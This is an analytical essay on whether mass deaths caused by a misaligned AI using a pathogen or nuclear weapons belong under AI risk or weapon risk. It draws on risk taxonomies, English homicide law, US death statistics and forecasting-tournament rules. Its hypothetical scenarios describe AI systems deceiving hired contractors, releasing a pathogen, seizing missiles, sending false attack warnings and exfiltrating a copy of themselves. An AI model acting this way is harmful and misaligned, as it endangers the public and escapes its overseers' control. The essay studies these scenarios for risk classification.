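# Whether harm done by a misaligned AI with weapons it builds counts as AI risk

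## The question and the terms it needs

People who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) describe two broad kinds of danger. A person may use an AI system to do harm, or an AI system may do harm that no person intended. In many of their scenarios, the deaths come from a kind of weapon that worried governments long before AI did, such as a pathogen, a chemical agent or a nuclear missile. These are usually called CBRN weapons, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. When an AI system with unintended goals kills people with one of these weapons, it is unclear whether the deaths count as AI risk or as a risk of the weapon.

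In a hypothetical case, a company trains an AI system to plan and run long projects. Training leaves the system with a goal that nobody at the company intended or noticed, and people stand in the way of that goal. The system hires contractors who do not know what their work is for and uses them to make and release a pathogen. Many people die, though no human wanted them to. The example leaves open whether the system could have killed as many people in some other way.

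One possible answer is that this is AI risk, because the system formed the plan and picked the pathogen, and might have used something else if the pathogen had been out of reach. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) take a similar approach in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They classify futures in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether that was a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system. They do not classify by weapon. In one of their stories, a robotics company at war with governments releases lethal pathogens, and they file it under institutions because people at the company formed the intent. If an AI system had released the same pathogens on its own initiative, the story would go under a different heading.

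Others would call the event a weapon risk, because the system could have done little without the pathogen, and the pathogen would have been just as deadly if a person had released it. *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that AI is an existential risk because some other technologies would endanger humanity, and AI will speed up their development and make them available to more people. A reader could accept both premises and still hold that the danger comes from those technologies and that AI is only one of several things speeding them up. The page also records the objection that many technologies speed up progress and that AI may be no worse than the rest.

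One can also answer "both", which is true because the deaths needed the AI system and the pathogen together. But anyone who then adds the totals under the two headings may count the same deaths twice.

### Cause, heading and answerability

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: what caused the deaths, which heading a risk list should put them under, and who is accountable for them.

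People commonly identify causes with the but-for test, which says that X caused Y if Y would not have happened, or would have been very unlikely, without X. If a tenant leaves a bath running and water comes through the ceiling of the flat below, the running bath caused the damage because the ceiling would otherwise be dry. In the invented event, the AI system passes this test easily. The pathogen passes too, unless the system would have switched to another weapon and killed as many people anyway. The contractors' work and the company's decision to train the system also pass. The test allows many causes and does not rank them. Someone who says "without the pathogen the AI could have done little" and someone who says "without the AI nobody would have made the pathogen" are both applying it correctly, and neither has a reason to reject the other's cause.

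The right heading depends on what the list is for. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) hold that a taxonomy is useful only so far as it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. Their counterexample is sorting harms by whether they fell on a prime-numbered day of the month, which would cover every case but help nobody. By their standard, a hospital planner has good reason to put the invented event under epidemics, and an AI developer has good reason to put it under AI. A list can also use both categories at different levels. *Dark Speculation* (2025) lists the autonomous design and possible release of new pathogens and the unauthorized control of advanced weapons, including nuclear arsenals, as separate classes of catastrophic AI risk. It separates them because each has its own causal path and perhaps its own loss distribution, meaning the probabilities of losses of different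 sizes. AI is therefore the heading and the weapon is the subdivision, though a biosecurity agency could equally reverse the two.

A court would look to the company, its managers and perhaps the contractors to answer for the harm, since neither a pathogen nor a computer program can usefully be sued or imprisoned. It is therefore consistent to say that the AI system and the pathogen were both among the causes of the hypothetical event, that it belongs under "epidemics" in one list and "AI" in another, and that a company is answerable for it.

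The word "responsibility" makes the confusion worse. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, divide AI risks according to whether primary responsibility lies with people who use AI as a tool, AI systems themselves, or the interactions of complex systems. They mean causal responsibility, and they use it to find where an intervention would work. On their scheme the AI system bears primary responsibility for the invented event, but this does not determine who is legally liable. Critch and Russell instead sort risks by the accountability of the AI's creators, so their classification of the event depends on what the company expected. The event belongs under "worse than expected" if the company foresaw a large impact but no substantial danger, and under "willful indifference" if it foresaw the danger and carried on for profit. The AI system's own intention does not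 affect this classification, although it decides the one in Critch's later taxonomy with Tsimerman.

### Source and means

The *source* of a harm is the agent whose choices start and steer it, and the *means* is the weapon or other tool the agent uses to cause it. When a burglar breaks a window with a brick, the burglar is the source and the brick is the means. In the invented event, the AI system is the source and the pathogen is the means.

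An AI system can be a source or a means, and the words misalignment and misuse mark the difference. A *misaligned* AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, give the example of a system whose confident answers stand up to human checking although the system knows they are wrong. *Misuse* is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about, as when a hacker has one help with an attack on critical infrastructure. (Shah and colleagues add that misuse goes against the developer's wishes. The definition here is wider and takes in a developer who builds a system in order to do harm.)

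In a second version of the invented event, a terrorist who wants to kill many people gets help from an AI system and releases the same pathogen. The illness and the hospitals' work are the same, but the source is now a person, and the AI system is part of the means. Most writers would readily classify this as misuse. Grey and Segerie put AI-assisted bioweapons in that category, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) goes further, describing CBRN risk in general as intentional harm by humans, in which AI makes a malicious actor more effective. That description fits the terrorist but leaves out the original event, in which the weapon is biological and no human is malicious.

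Other schemes put the terrorist's attack and the invented event in the same category. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, has one category for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, including weapons development. The category applies whether the harm comes from malicious people, misaligned AI systems or a failure in the system.

Suppose that an AI system in a country's missile-warning network reports an attack that is not happening, and the country's leaders believe it and launch nuclear weapons. The missiles do the same damage whatever led to the launch, but the source of the harm is hard to name. If the system simply misread its data, nobody chose the harm as such. The false report started it, and leaders who thought they were answering an attack carried it on. Shah and colleagues would call the AI's part in this a mistake, their word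 for cases where a system causes harm without knowing that it will. But a misaligned system might also send the false report on purpose, to provoke the war. An outside observer would see the same report and the same launch in both cases, and could not tell from them whether the AI system was the source of the harm or a faulty instrument.

A harm can also have more than one source. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. They count this as both misalignment and misuse, and they warn that their areas of risk can overlap and don't cover every risk.

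### Torres on agents and tools

The distinction between source and means has an earlier parallel in the study of existential risks, the events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In 2016 Émile P. Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, complained that scholars in this field had written at length about dangerous technologies but had said almost nothing about who would use them. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET, 2016) announced the resulting paper with Torres's example of a gun pointed at someone's head. Someone judging the danger could study the gun, but would also want to know something about the person holding it.

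*Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) counts as an agent anything capable of choosing what it does, whatever it is made of, and as a tool any technology that could serve an agent's purposes. In Torres's account, a tool has only the potential to cause a catastrophe until an agent uses it, and the pair is called an "agent-tool coupling". An earlier post, *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* (Torres, 2016), allows for perhaps "one or two exceptions" to this claim. The version in Torres's 2017 book, as quoted in *Phil Torres's Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* (Umbrello, 2018), holds only "under normal circumstances".

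*Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) relies heavily on a thought experiment about two worlds. World A has many kinds of weapons that could destroy it, and nearly every citizen has access to them. World B has one such weapon, and a quarter of the population has access to it. World B looks safer until Torres adds that pacifists live in A and psychopaths in B. This shows that counting weapons is a poor way to measure danger, but not that agents matter more than tools, since a world of psychopaths with no such weapon would be safer than either.

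The agent also doesn't need to intend harm. Torres distinguishes "terror" from "error" and calculates how likely error is in one example. If 500 people each have a 1 percent chance per decade of accidentally pressing a doomsday button, and the accidents are independent, the chance that nobody presses it in a decade is 0.99 to the power of 500, or less than 1 percent. The false alarm is also a case of error if the system and the leaders all acted in good faith.

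Torres classifies superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, as an agent, while observing that the literature usually treats it as a technological risk. *Agential Risks* lists it first among five kinds of agent, followed by lone actors with private grievances, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. A system counts as an agent if it has at least human-level intelligence, while narrow AI systems remain tools that others may use. Torres also writes that superintelligence, like the other agents on the list, poses no *direct* threat and becomes dangerous when coupled to a tool. The examples include a pathogen made in automated laboratories and false signals in early-warning systems that provoke a nuclear war. This is close to the "both" answer on the question of cause, but Torres still lists superintelligence as an agent, whatever tool it uses.

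The human-level threshold is the weakest part of Torres's account. Torres defines an agent as something that can choose its actions, and a system might do that while falling well short of human intelligence in other respects. The AI in the invented event needs to plan, hire and conceal, but it does not need to be superintelligent. If the definition is right, such a system is already an agent, and the threshold is at best a rough guide to when AI agents become dangerous.

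Torres's later work reconnects agents and tools. The article with the two worlds proposes that government agencies study which agents would choose which weapons, because someone who wants every human dead would choose differently from someone who wants only industrial civilization to fall. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) classifies agents by their aims, then asks separately who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened. The second inquiry draws on Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom". Torres wants to combine the two inquiries, which is a reason to consider both while keeping them distinct.

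### What the filing changes

The label matters because people use it to divide up work. Suppose a foundation has one fund for biosecurity and another for AI safety. Disease surveillance and vaccines help against a pathogen whether a terrorist or an AI system releases it, and preventing misalignment helps whether the system would have chosen a pathogen or a missile. If each fund's managers assume that a pathogen attack by an AI system is the other fund's responsibility, neither will support work on it.

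Misuse and misalignment also call for different safety tests. Shah and colleagues sort their risk areas by which actor has bad intent because the remedies differ. Against misuse, a developer can limit dangerous capabilities to vetted users, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and have its own testers try to misuse the model to see how far they get. Vetting users does little in the invented event, where no user asked for a pathogen. Against misalignment, the paper proposes better oversight during training and, if that fails, restricting the system's access as if it were an untrusted insider. Some measures, especially monitoring, help against both. But testing whether a model refuses terrorists' requests doesn't show whether it would build a weapon without being asked.

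In research, the aims of preventing misalignment and preventing misuse may even conflict. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers artificial general intelligence, hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in virtually all mental abilities. If such a system is misaligned, it may take power for itself. If it does what its operators want, they gain enormous power, and some of them may have terrible aims. People cannot carry out a plan with a system they cannot steer, so reducing misalignment can make misuse easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly have this effect, though other approaches could in principle avoid it. If they are right, counting the invented event as misuse because it involved a bioweapon would not only misclassify it but also understate the case for alignment research and overstate the case against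 it.

Legislators face the same choice when they define the harms a law covers. If a law covers only what people do with AI systems, it could exclude harm that a misaligned AI does with weapons it builds. A terrorist who uses AI to build weapons could fall outside a law that covers only what AI systems do unprompted.

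## People who kill with weapons: how criminal law and death statistics record it

When one person shoots another dead, people say that the shooter killed the victim with a gun. The argument for counting the hypothetical event as AI risk applies the same description, with the AI system as the shooter and the pathogen as the gun. Criminal courts and public health statisticians have both long recorded killings with weapons. They treat the weapon quite differently because a court must identify whom it may punish, while statisticians want counts that help prevent further deaths.

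### The killer in criminal law

Courts largely ignore the weapon when they decide who committed a homicide. At Benjamin Field's 2019 trial in England for the murder of Peter Farquhar, the judge told the jury that a person commits murder by unlawfully causing someone's death with intent to kill. The definition, which appears in the Court of Appeal's *R. v. Benjamin Field* (2026), does not mention a weapon. The prosecution alleged that Field had given Farquhar whisky or a sedative, smothered him, or done some combination of these.

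The weapon affects proof and punishment, but it doesn't change who the murderer is. Prosecutors have to show that what the accused did caused the death. In April the Court of Appeal (2026) quashed Field's conviction, partly because the judge's directions let the jury convict on the basis of smothering without first finding that any smothering had happened. English law also sets a starting point of 30 years for the minimum term when an adult murders with a firearm, compared with 15 years for a murder with no such feature.

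The but-for test, which lawyers call "factual causation", rules some people out. In *White*, an English case of 1910, a man poisoned his mother's drink, but she died of something else, so he had not caused her death and was guilty only of attempted murder. *Causation in homicide* (2024), a paper on difficult cases, cites *White* while questioning how useful the test is. It quotes the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who recalled Pascal's remark that if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, the whole face of the earth would have changed. Because the test would count even the length of her nose as a cause of later events, the law needs a second rule for how far back to trace causes.

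H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known account of that rule in *Causation in the Law*, first published in 1959. Suppose one person creates a dangerous situation and a second person, acting freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the facts, exploits it to do harm. If the two are not working together, the second person's act normally relieves the first of responsibility for the result. Lawyers call the second act an intervening act. To illustrate the idea, Williams said that urging people to do something may make them much more likely to do it, but doesn't cause them to do it in the way that putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil.

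The House of Lords applied the principle strictly in *Kennedy* in 2007. As *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008) recounts, Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. The judges ruled that someone who supplies a drug in this way is never guilty of manslaughter if the user is a fully informed and responsible adult.

Field's appeals depended on whether Farquhar's decision to drink the whisky was informed. Farquhar knew what he was drinking but, on the prosecution's case, did not know that Field, who gave him the whisky, wanted him to die. In 2021 the Court of Appeal thought this enough to uphold the conviction. It compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a false friend has promised to rescue him. In 2026 a different panel of judges disagreed. They held that Field's hidden intention did not change what Farquhar was doing or make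 his decision uninformed, and that Field's position on the whisky was legally the same as the drug supplier's in *Kennedy*. They ordered a retrial but gave the prosecution permission to appeal to the Supreme Court, so the question remains unsettled.

The same distinction applies to the contractors in the invented event. If they believe they are handling a harmless sample, their work does not break the causal chain from the AI system's plan to the deaths. Contractors who know they are handling a dangerous pathogen, but not why the client wants it, are closer to Farquhar. Under the reasoning of the 2026 judgment, they would be harder to treat as mere instruments.

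### Suppliers and innocent agents

Someone who helps a murderer can be guilty of a crime even if, under the intervening act principle, he did not cause the death. Suppose a dealer sells a gun to a customer, knowing that the customer plans to shoot his wife and wanting to help. The customer's decision to fire is free and informed, so the dealer has not caused the death in Hart and Honoré's sense, but the law still holds him liable as an accomplice to the customer's crime. Florida, for example, treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal in the first degree, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. A dealer who had no idea what the customer planned is not an accomplice, though he may have broken other laws about selling guns. In *Kennedy*, the supplier could not be an accomplice because injecting oneself is not a crime,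 so there was no crime to assist.

A different doctrine applies when the person who performs the fatal act is not criminally responsible for it. In *R v Michael*, an English case of 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse saw no need for it and left it on the mantelpiece, where her five-year-old child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The court treated the mother as if she had killed the baby herself. Lawyers call someone in the child's position an *innocent agent*. The term also covers adults who act under a serious delusion or have been tricked about the facts.

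The doctrine fits the terrorist in the second version of the invented event fairly well. If the terrorist has an AI system carry out the attack, the terrorist is the killer. But the doctrine requires that someone behind the innocent agent intend the crime. In the original version, the deceived contractors are the innocent agents, and the AI system directs them. The company behind the system intended no deaths, so a court that traced the killing back in this way would have to stop at a computer program.

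The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, covers both causation and the mental element of crimes. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood* (2025) quotes the commission's warning of "liability gaps" in which no person or company is liable for what an AI system has done. The gap need not be total. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports a separate legal statement on English private law, according to which people and businesses can be liable for harms linked to AI even though an AI system cannot. The company in the invented event might therefore have to pay damages for negligence. The law finds no murderer in that event because of limits on whom it can punish, so the lack of one is not evidence about whether the AI system chose the deaths.

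### The Florida investigation

Prosecutors in Florida are already dealing with a milder version of the problem. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded five at Florida State University. Law enforcement officials say the accused man had consulted ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about weapons and where to attack, according to WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026). A year after the shooting, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

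Uthmeier's comparison treats the chatbot as someone who advised the killer, a role that fits neither the murderer analogy nor the gun analogy. He was relying on Florida's rule about people who aid or counsel a crime. OpenAI denies responsibility. When the family of one of the victims sued the company, WGCU reports, a spokesman said in a statement that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged any harm. That account makes ChatGPT sound more like a library book than an adviser. An accomplice ordinarily has to intend to help, and it is far from clear what would count as a chatbot intending to help, or whose state of mind at the company could count in its place.

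Uthmeier acknowledges that ChatGPT is not a person, and he is investigating the company. The civil suit that Florida filed in June 2026 relies on negligence and product liability, among other claims, and so treats ChatGPT as a manufacturer's product. In September he said he would push for new laws to punish companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). He would have less need of such laws if existing ones plainly covered the case. Late that month, Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, still described the criminal investigation as a look at possible charges.

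### The killer and the weapon in death statistics

Death statistics record both the killer's role and the weapon. Coders in the United States give each death a code for its underlying cause from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains. *ICD Injury Codes and Matrices*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), divides the external cause of an injury into mechanism and intent. The mechanism is whatever transferred energy to the body, such as a fall or a car crash. The intent covers whether someone inflicted the injury on purpose and, if so, whether that was the victim or another person.

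The external cause of injury matrix is a grid with mechanisms down the side and five intents along the top: unintentional, suicide, homicide, undetermined, and legal intervention or war. The CSTE's *Mortality Surveillance Data Frameworks Quality Control and Resources* (2025), a guide from an association of US epidemiologists, specifies that the matrix uses only the underlying cause of death. Each injury death therefore has one code and falls in one cell.

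If a man shoots his neighbour dead, the death gets a code in the range X93 to X95. Fingerhut's *External Cause of Injury Mortality Matrix for ICD-10* (2002) places these codes where the firearm row meets the homicide column. The death counts towards both totals, so nobody has to decide whether it was "really" a homicide or a gun death.

The latest final figures are for 2024. The homicide and suicide columns below come from CDC counts in Pew Research Center's *What the data says about gun deaths in the U.S.* (2026). The row for other means was calculated by subtraction.

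| Deaths in the US, 2024 | Homicide | Suicide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firearm | 15,364 | 27,593 |
| Other means | 4,798 | 21,231 |
| All means | 20,162 | 48,824 |

Firearms also killed 636 people in encounters with law enforcement, 450 by accident and 404 in circumstances that investigators could not determine, which brings the firearm total to 44,447. Adding that total to the 20,162 homicides gives 64,609, which counts the 15,364 firearm homicides twice. The number of people who died by homicide, by firearm or by both is 49,245. Adding a total for AI risk to a total for biological risk could count some harm twice in the same way.

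Even with both facts recorded, people setting priorities still have to decide how to group the cells. The CDC's *10 Leading Causes of Injury Deaths, United States, 2024* lists firearm suicide and firearm homicide separately, in fourth and fifth place, behind unintentional traffic deaths at 41,241. If the CDC ranked firearm deaths as one group, they would overtake traffic deaths. Likewise, a biosecurity agency and an AI safety agency could group the same grid of possible catastrophes differently and disagree about what is most urgent.

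In the matrix, the column a death goes in also depends on who did the killing. A fatal shooting by a police officer in the line of duty goes under legal intervention, though the weapon and the wound may be the same as in a homicide. Fingerhut's version includes codes for terrorism, which all fall under homicide except those for a terrorist's own suicide. Even the rows are partly a matter of convention, since deaths from a terrorist's biological weapon go in the row for poisoning, while deaths from a biological weapon in war go in a row for other specified mechanisms.

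The terrorist's attack would thus count as homicide by poisoning, and the figures would not record the AI system that helped. The two deaths at Florida State University likewise belong under firearm homicide, whatever ChatGPT contributed. The invented event is harder to classify because homicide requires another person who inflicts the injury, and no person meant to inflict this one. Coders might put the deaths under unintentional or undetermined injury, or under an infectious disease, which the injury matrix does not cover.

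The matrix already puts a similar case, deaths from dog bites, in the unintentional column. A dog that attacks a child has in some sense picked its victim, but the columns classify deaths by human intent. An analyst who wanted the matrix to cover AI systems that kill on their own initiative would need to add them to the possible answers to "by whom", but could leave the pathogen row as it is.

### The AI system as murderer or as gun

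In one of the two rival analogies, the AI system is the murderer and the pathogen is its weapon, while in the other, the AI system is the gun and the killer is whoever built or used it.

The system's behavior supports the analogy to a murderer. In the hypothetical event, it chooses a pathogen from among the possible weapons, hires people and hides its purpose from them. If a contractor backed out, it would presumably look for another. A gun does none of these things. The resemblance is even closer if the system would also switch weapons when one became unavailable. How far agents actually switch is an empirical question, and efforts to restrict other means of killing provide evidence on it.

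An AI system is most like a gun in its origin and legal position. A company designed and trained the system and can in principle alter it or withdraw it from sale. The system has no money of its own to pay damages and no legal duties to break. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* quotes the Law Commission as saying that if AI systems became legal persons, the law would need a way to punish one that committed a crime.

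These points are correct, but they do not show that the AI system is only a means. Where a thing came from is a separate matter from what it does now. Legal responsibility is also a poor guide to who made a choice. A nine-year-old in England is too young to be convicted of a crime, but one who pushes another child into a canal on purpose has still chosen to do it. A source is defined as the agent whose choices start and steer the harm, so the murderer analogy describes the invented event better. The gun analogy needs someone to hold the gun, and here there is nobody. At most, the system could be compared to a defective gun that goes off in a shop, but the system also hires contractors, which a defective gun cannot do.

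When a terrorist uses an AI system for advice, comparing the system to a gun, or at least to an adviser, works well enough. In an intermediate case, a terrorist tells a system to kill as many people as it can and leaves it to choose the weapon, place and time. That is more like hiring an assassin than buying a gun. But a court could convict a human assassin along with the terrorist, and it could not convict the AI system. The case is still misuse, because a person intended the harm, but a description that mentions only the terrorist would leave out the system, which made most of the decisions.

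The murderer analogy causes a problem if people apply it in law. Under Hart and Honoré's principle, a free and informed choice by the AI system would tend to relieve the company of responsibility, much as parents aren't responsible for a murder their adult son commits. But a company shapes its system's goals far more directly than parents shape a son's, and it sells the result. For now, an AI system cannot be the principle's "second person" because it is not a legal person, though a company might still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its system did. People can avoid the problem by using the analogy to describe what happened and the law of product liability and negligence to decide who pays.

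### The argument that the danger is people

Some critics go further than the gun analogy and hold that the real danger is human weakness in general. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the argument from human frailty. They assembled it from statements in the media and do not attribute all of it to any one critic. The argument concerns existential risk, which they take to mean mainly human extinction. The weaknesses include ignorance, recklessness and malice, in organizations as well as individuals, and can affect how people design, use and regulate AI systems.

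The critics assume that AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties. They have good reason to do that anyway, since careless engineers and malicious users cause plenty of harm short of extinction. The critics conclude that little needs to be spent on scenarios in which an AI system takes over.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the last step. A good reason to work on human failings doesn't show that work on takeover scenarios is unnecessary, and people may need to study those scenarios to learn which failings matter most. Swoboda and colleagues also question the opening premise, because researchers who work separately might each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous when others combine their results. A defender can answer that combining results carelessly is itself a human failing, and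 they grant that this has some merit. But if every such case counts as frailty, then so does every harm from any technology, once one traces the decisions back far enough, and the premise is true of all technologies rather than AI in particular.

That reply has the same problem as the Cleopatra's nose example. "Without human frailty there would be no disaster" is a but-for claim, and it may well be true of the invented event, since somebody at the company failed to notice the system's goal. But the disaster also would not have happened without the system's plan. To show that people are the real danger and not just one cause, the critic has to trace the harm back past the AI system's choices and treat them as mere links in the causal chain. If the killer were human, the law would stop at the killer's choices. The murderer and gun analogies differ on whether to stop at an AI system's choices,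 so the frailty argument cannot settle that question.

Swoboda and colleagues add that humanity may get only one chance to handle superintelligent AI correctly, and that people may be unable to overcome their failings well enough. They note that leading experts disagree so widely about the danger that at least one camp must be badly wrong. But they accept that many serious risks from AI would shrink if people dealt with familiar human limitations. Dealing with those limitations is useful advice for the company in the invented event, however the deaths are classified.

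They also examine the claim that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous system, including when they decide whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction. People would then be like the gun dealer, who can refuse to sell. They answer that a superintelligent system would not need permission, because it could break into the relevant computer networks. But the invented event requires only a system well short of superintelligence, and the people who control laboratories and arsenals would have a better chance of refusing such a system access in time.

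## Forecasting tournaments: deciding whether a catastrophe was caused by AI

Forecasters who estimate the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity have to agree beforehand on which catastrophes count as caused by AI. Otherwise, two people who expect exactly the same future could give different probabilities, because one would attribute an AI system's pathogen attack to AI and the other to biology.

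This problem arose across dozens of questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them, organized it. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters. They debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours doing so, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

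Forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked in time to reward good forecasters. For the long-range questions, the organizers therefore also asked participants to predict one another's answers, and gave higher scores to those who did so accurately. This makes a clear attribution rule even more important, because participants predicting others' answers must also guess how the others understood the question.

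### The rule for nuclear weapons

One question was about the chance that incidents involving nuclear weapons would, within five years, kill more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of that period. The weapons could be the "direct" or the "proximate" cause, so the count would include both people killed outright and people who died later in a nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail.

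For proximate causes, the organizers added a time limit to the but-for test, so nuclear weapons could count only if they were substantially involved in the year before the event. As a check, they suggested imagining that the weapons had unexpectedly failed. If the failure would not have dramatically reduced the probability of the event, the weapons were not a proximate cause. A panel of experts would decide cases on which reasonable people disagreed.

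The one-year window limits how far back the test looks for causes. A conventional war in 2060 might never have started without some nuclear standoff in the 2020s, but the standoff would fall outside the window. Criminal courts stop tracing causes at a later person's free choice, whereas the tournament stops at a date, so the two can give different results. If the same window applied to AI, a system that designed a pathogen would not count as a cause if a government stored the pathogen for three years and then used it. A system that spent three years on its own plan would still count if it was directing the plan at the end.

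This rule classifies a catastrophe by its means, so it makes no difference whether a president, a terrorist group or a misaligned AI system launches the missiles. The tournament's question about engineered pathogens works the same way. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* quotes it, the question is whether a genetically engineered pathogen will be the cause of death for more than 1 percent of humanity, whoever releases it.

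### An AI system with a weapon in reserve

Suppose a misaligned AI system has taken control of a country's nuclear missiles and is about to launch them. The chance that a tenth of humanity will die is 90 percent. (The numbers here are invented.) The system has no other weapon, so if the missiles failed, the chance would fall to 5 percent, which allows for the system improvising another attack. That fall is dramatic, so the missiles count as a cause.

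The same system might also have a pathogen in reserve, to release if the missiles fail. Their failure would then lower the chance of catastrophe only to 80 percent. Most people would not call that drop dramatic, so the missiles are no longer a proximate cause, even though the launch and the deaths are exactly as before and the system never releases the pathogen.

The other half of the rule may prevent this result. If the explosions kill more than a tenth of humanity, the missiles are presumably a direct cause, and the organizers applied the but-for test only to proximate causes. The pathogen in reserve would then matter only if most of the deaths were indirect, for instance from famine in a nuclear winter. It would still be odd for the missiles to count when the blasts killed 11 percent of humanity but not when they killed 9 percent and famine pushed the toll past 10 percent.

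The same check applies to the AI system. If the system had failed before the launch, and nobody else wanted a war, the chance of catastrophe would have dropped from 90 percent to almost nothing, with or without the pathogen. The system therefore passes the check in both versions, while the missiles pass in only one. This is a good argument for counting such an event as AI risk, because when an agent has several means available, the catastrophe depends much more on the agent than on any one of them.

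The AI system passes the test because nothing would have taken its place, not because it is an agent. Suppose a general in the same country had been planning to launch the missiles that week anyway, so that the chance of catastrophe without the AI system was 85 percent. The system's failure would then have made little difference, so the system would fail the test for the same reason the missiles did.

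More capable AI systems would have more weapons to choose from, so any single weapon would pass the test less often. A forecaster who became more worried about AI could therefore have a reason to lower the probability of a catastrophe proximately caused by nuclear weapons, even while expecting AI systems to use them.

### Two weapons that would each have been enough

In the last example the pathogen stayed in reserve. The but-for test works even less well if the system launches the missiles and releases the pathogen on the same day, and each alone would have killed a fifth of humanity. If either weapon were removed, the other would still kill far more than a tenth. Neither is therefore a but-for cause of the catastrophe, and a panel that applied the test strictly would have to conclude that neither caused it.

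Philosophers call this overdetermination, and lawyers have a standard example of it. Two people separately start fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Courts have generally held both people liable, because otherwise each could escape liability by arguing that the other's fire would have destroyed the house anyway.

Oddly, weaker weapons can qualify as but-for causes when stronger ones would not. Suppose the missiles kill 6 percent of humanity and the pathogen kills a different 7 percent. The total of 13 percent is over the threshold, but removing either weapon would have kept it under, so each is a but-for cause of crossing it. If both weapons had been three times as deadly, either alone would have crossed the threshold, so neither would be a but-for cause.

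Much of this depends on how "the event" is described. If the event is that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, the missiles fail the test in the case of the two deadlier weapons. If it is that particular people die in particular explosions on a particular day, the missiles pass, since without them nobody would have died in an explosion. The tournament's wording gives some support to both descriptions. "Incidents involving nuclear weapons" suggests the narrower one, but participants had to forecast a death toll, which suggests the broader one.

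Making the description narrower doesn't fully solve the problem either. The wind on the day of the launch decides which towns the fallout reaches, so it is a but-for cause of those particular deaths. A description narrow enough to count every weapon as a cause will also count many weather conditions. In these two-weapon examples, the AI system passes the but-for test on either description because it is behind both weapons. The choice of description would matter if two misaligned systems had attacked independently.

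### What questions about AI count

Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, gives the headline of the extinction question as the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". It does not specify when an AI system counts as the cause. The nuclear rule could apply to AI as described above, but forecasters could also interpret "cause" more loosely.

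In their written arguments, several teams of participants named familiar weapons as ways AI might kill a large part of humanity. One team reported that many of its members had cited a "super pathogen" that an AI system might develop or release, by accident or on purpose. Another imagined a military computer virus that learns to improve itself, passes a test in which it has to start a nuclear war, and then decides to start a real one. If that happened, the forecasters who described it would want the AI question to resolve yes, and the nuclear question would very probably resolve yes too.

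The tournament's questions about biological weapons might also leave out a pathogen attack by an AI system. The tournament asked how often states and non-state actors would use such weapons, and it defined a non-state actor as an individual, a group of individuals or an organization with no official link to a state. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams points out that deliberate release by an AI system might not fit either category. Experts on biological risk gave a median probability of 10.25 percent that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity, against 4 percent for superforecasters, but the two groups were much closer on the use of biological weapons by states and non-state actors. The experts may have been thinking of routes that those questions left out, such as release by an AI system. Williams also allows that one or both groups may have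 failed to connect their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes.

In the hypothetical event, a panel might still attribute the deaths to a non-state actor because the contractors who released the pathogen are individuals, even though they did not know what they were doing.

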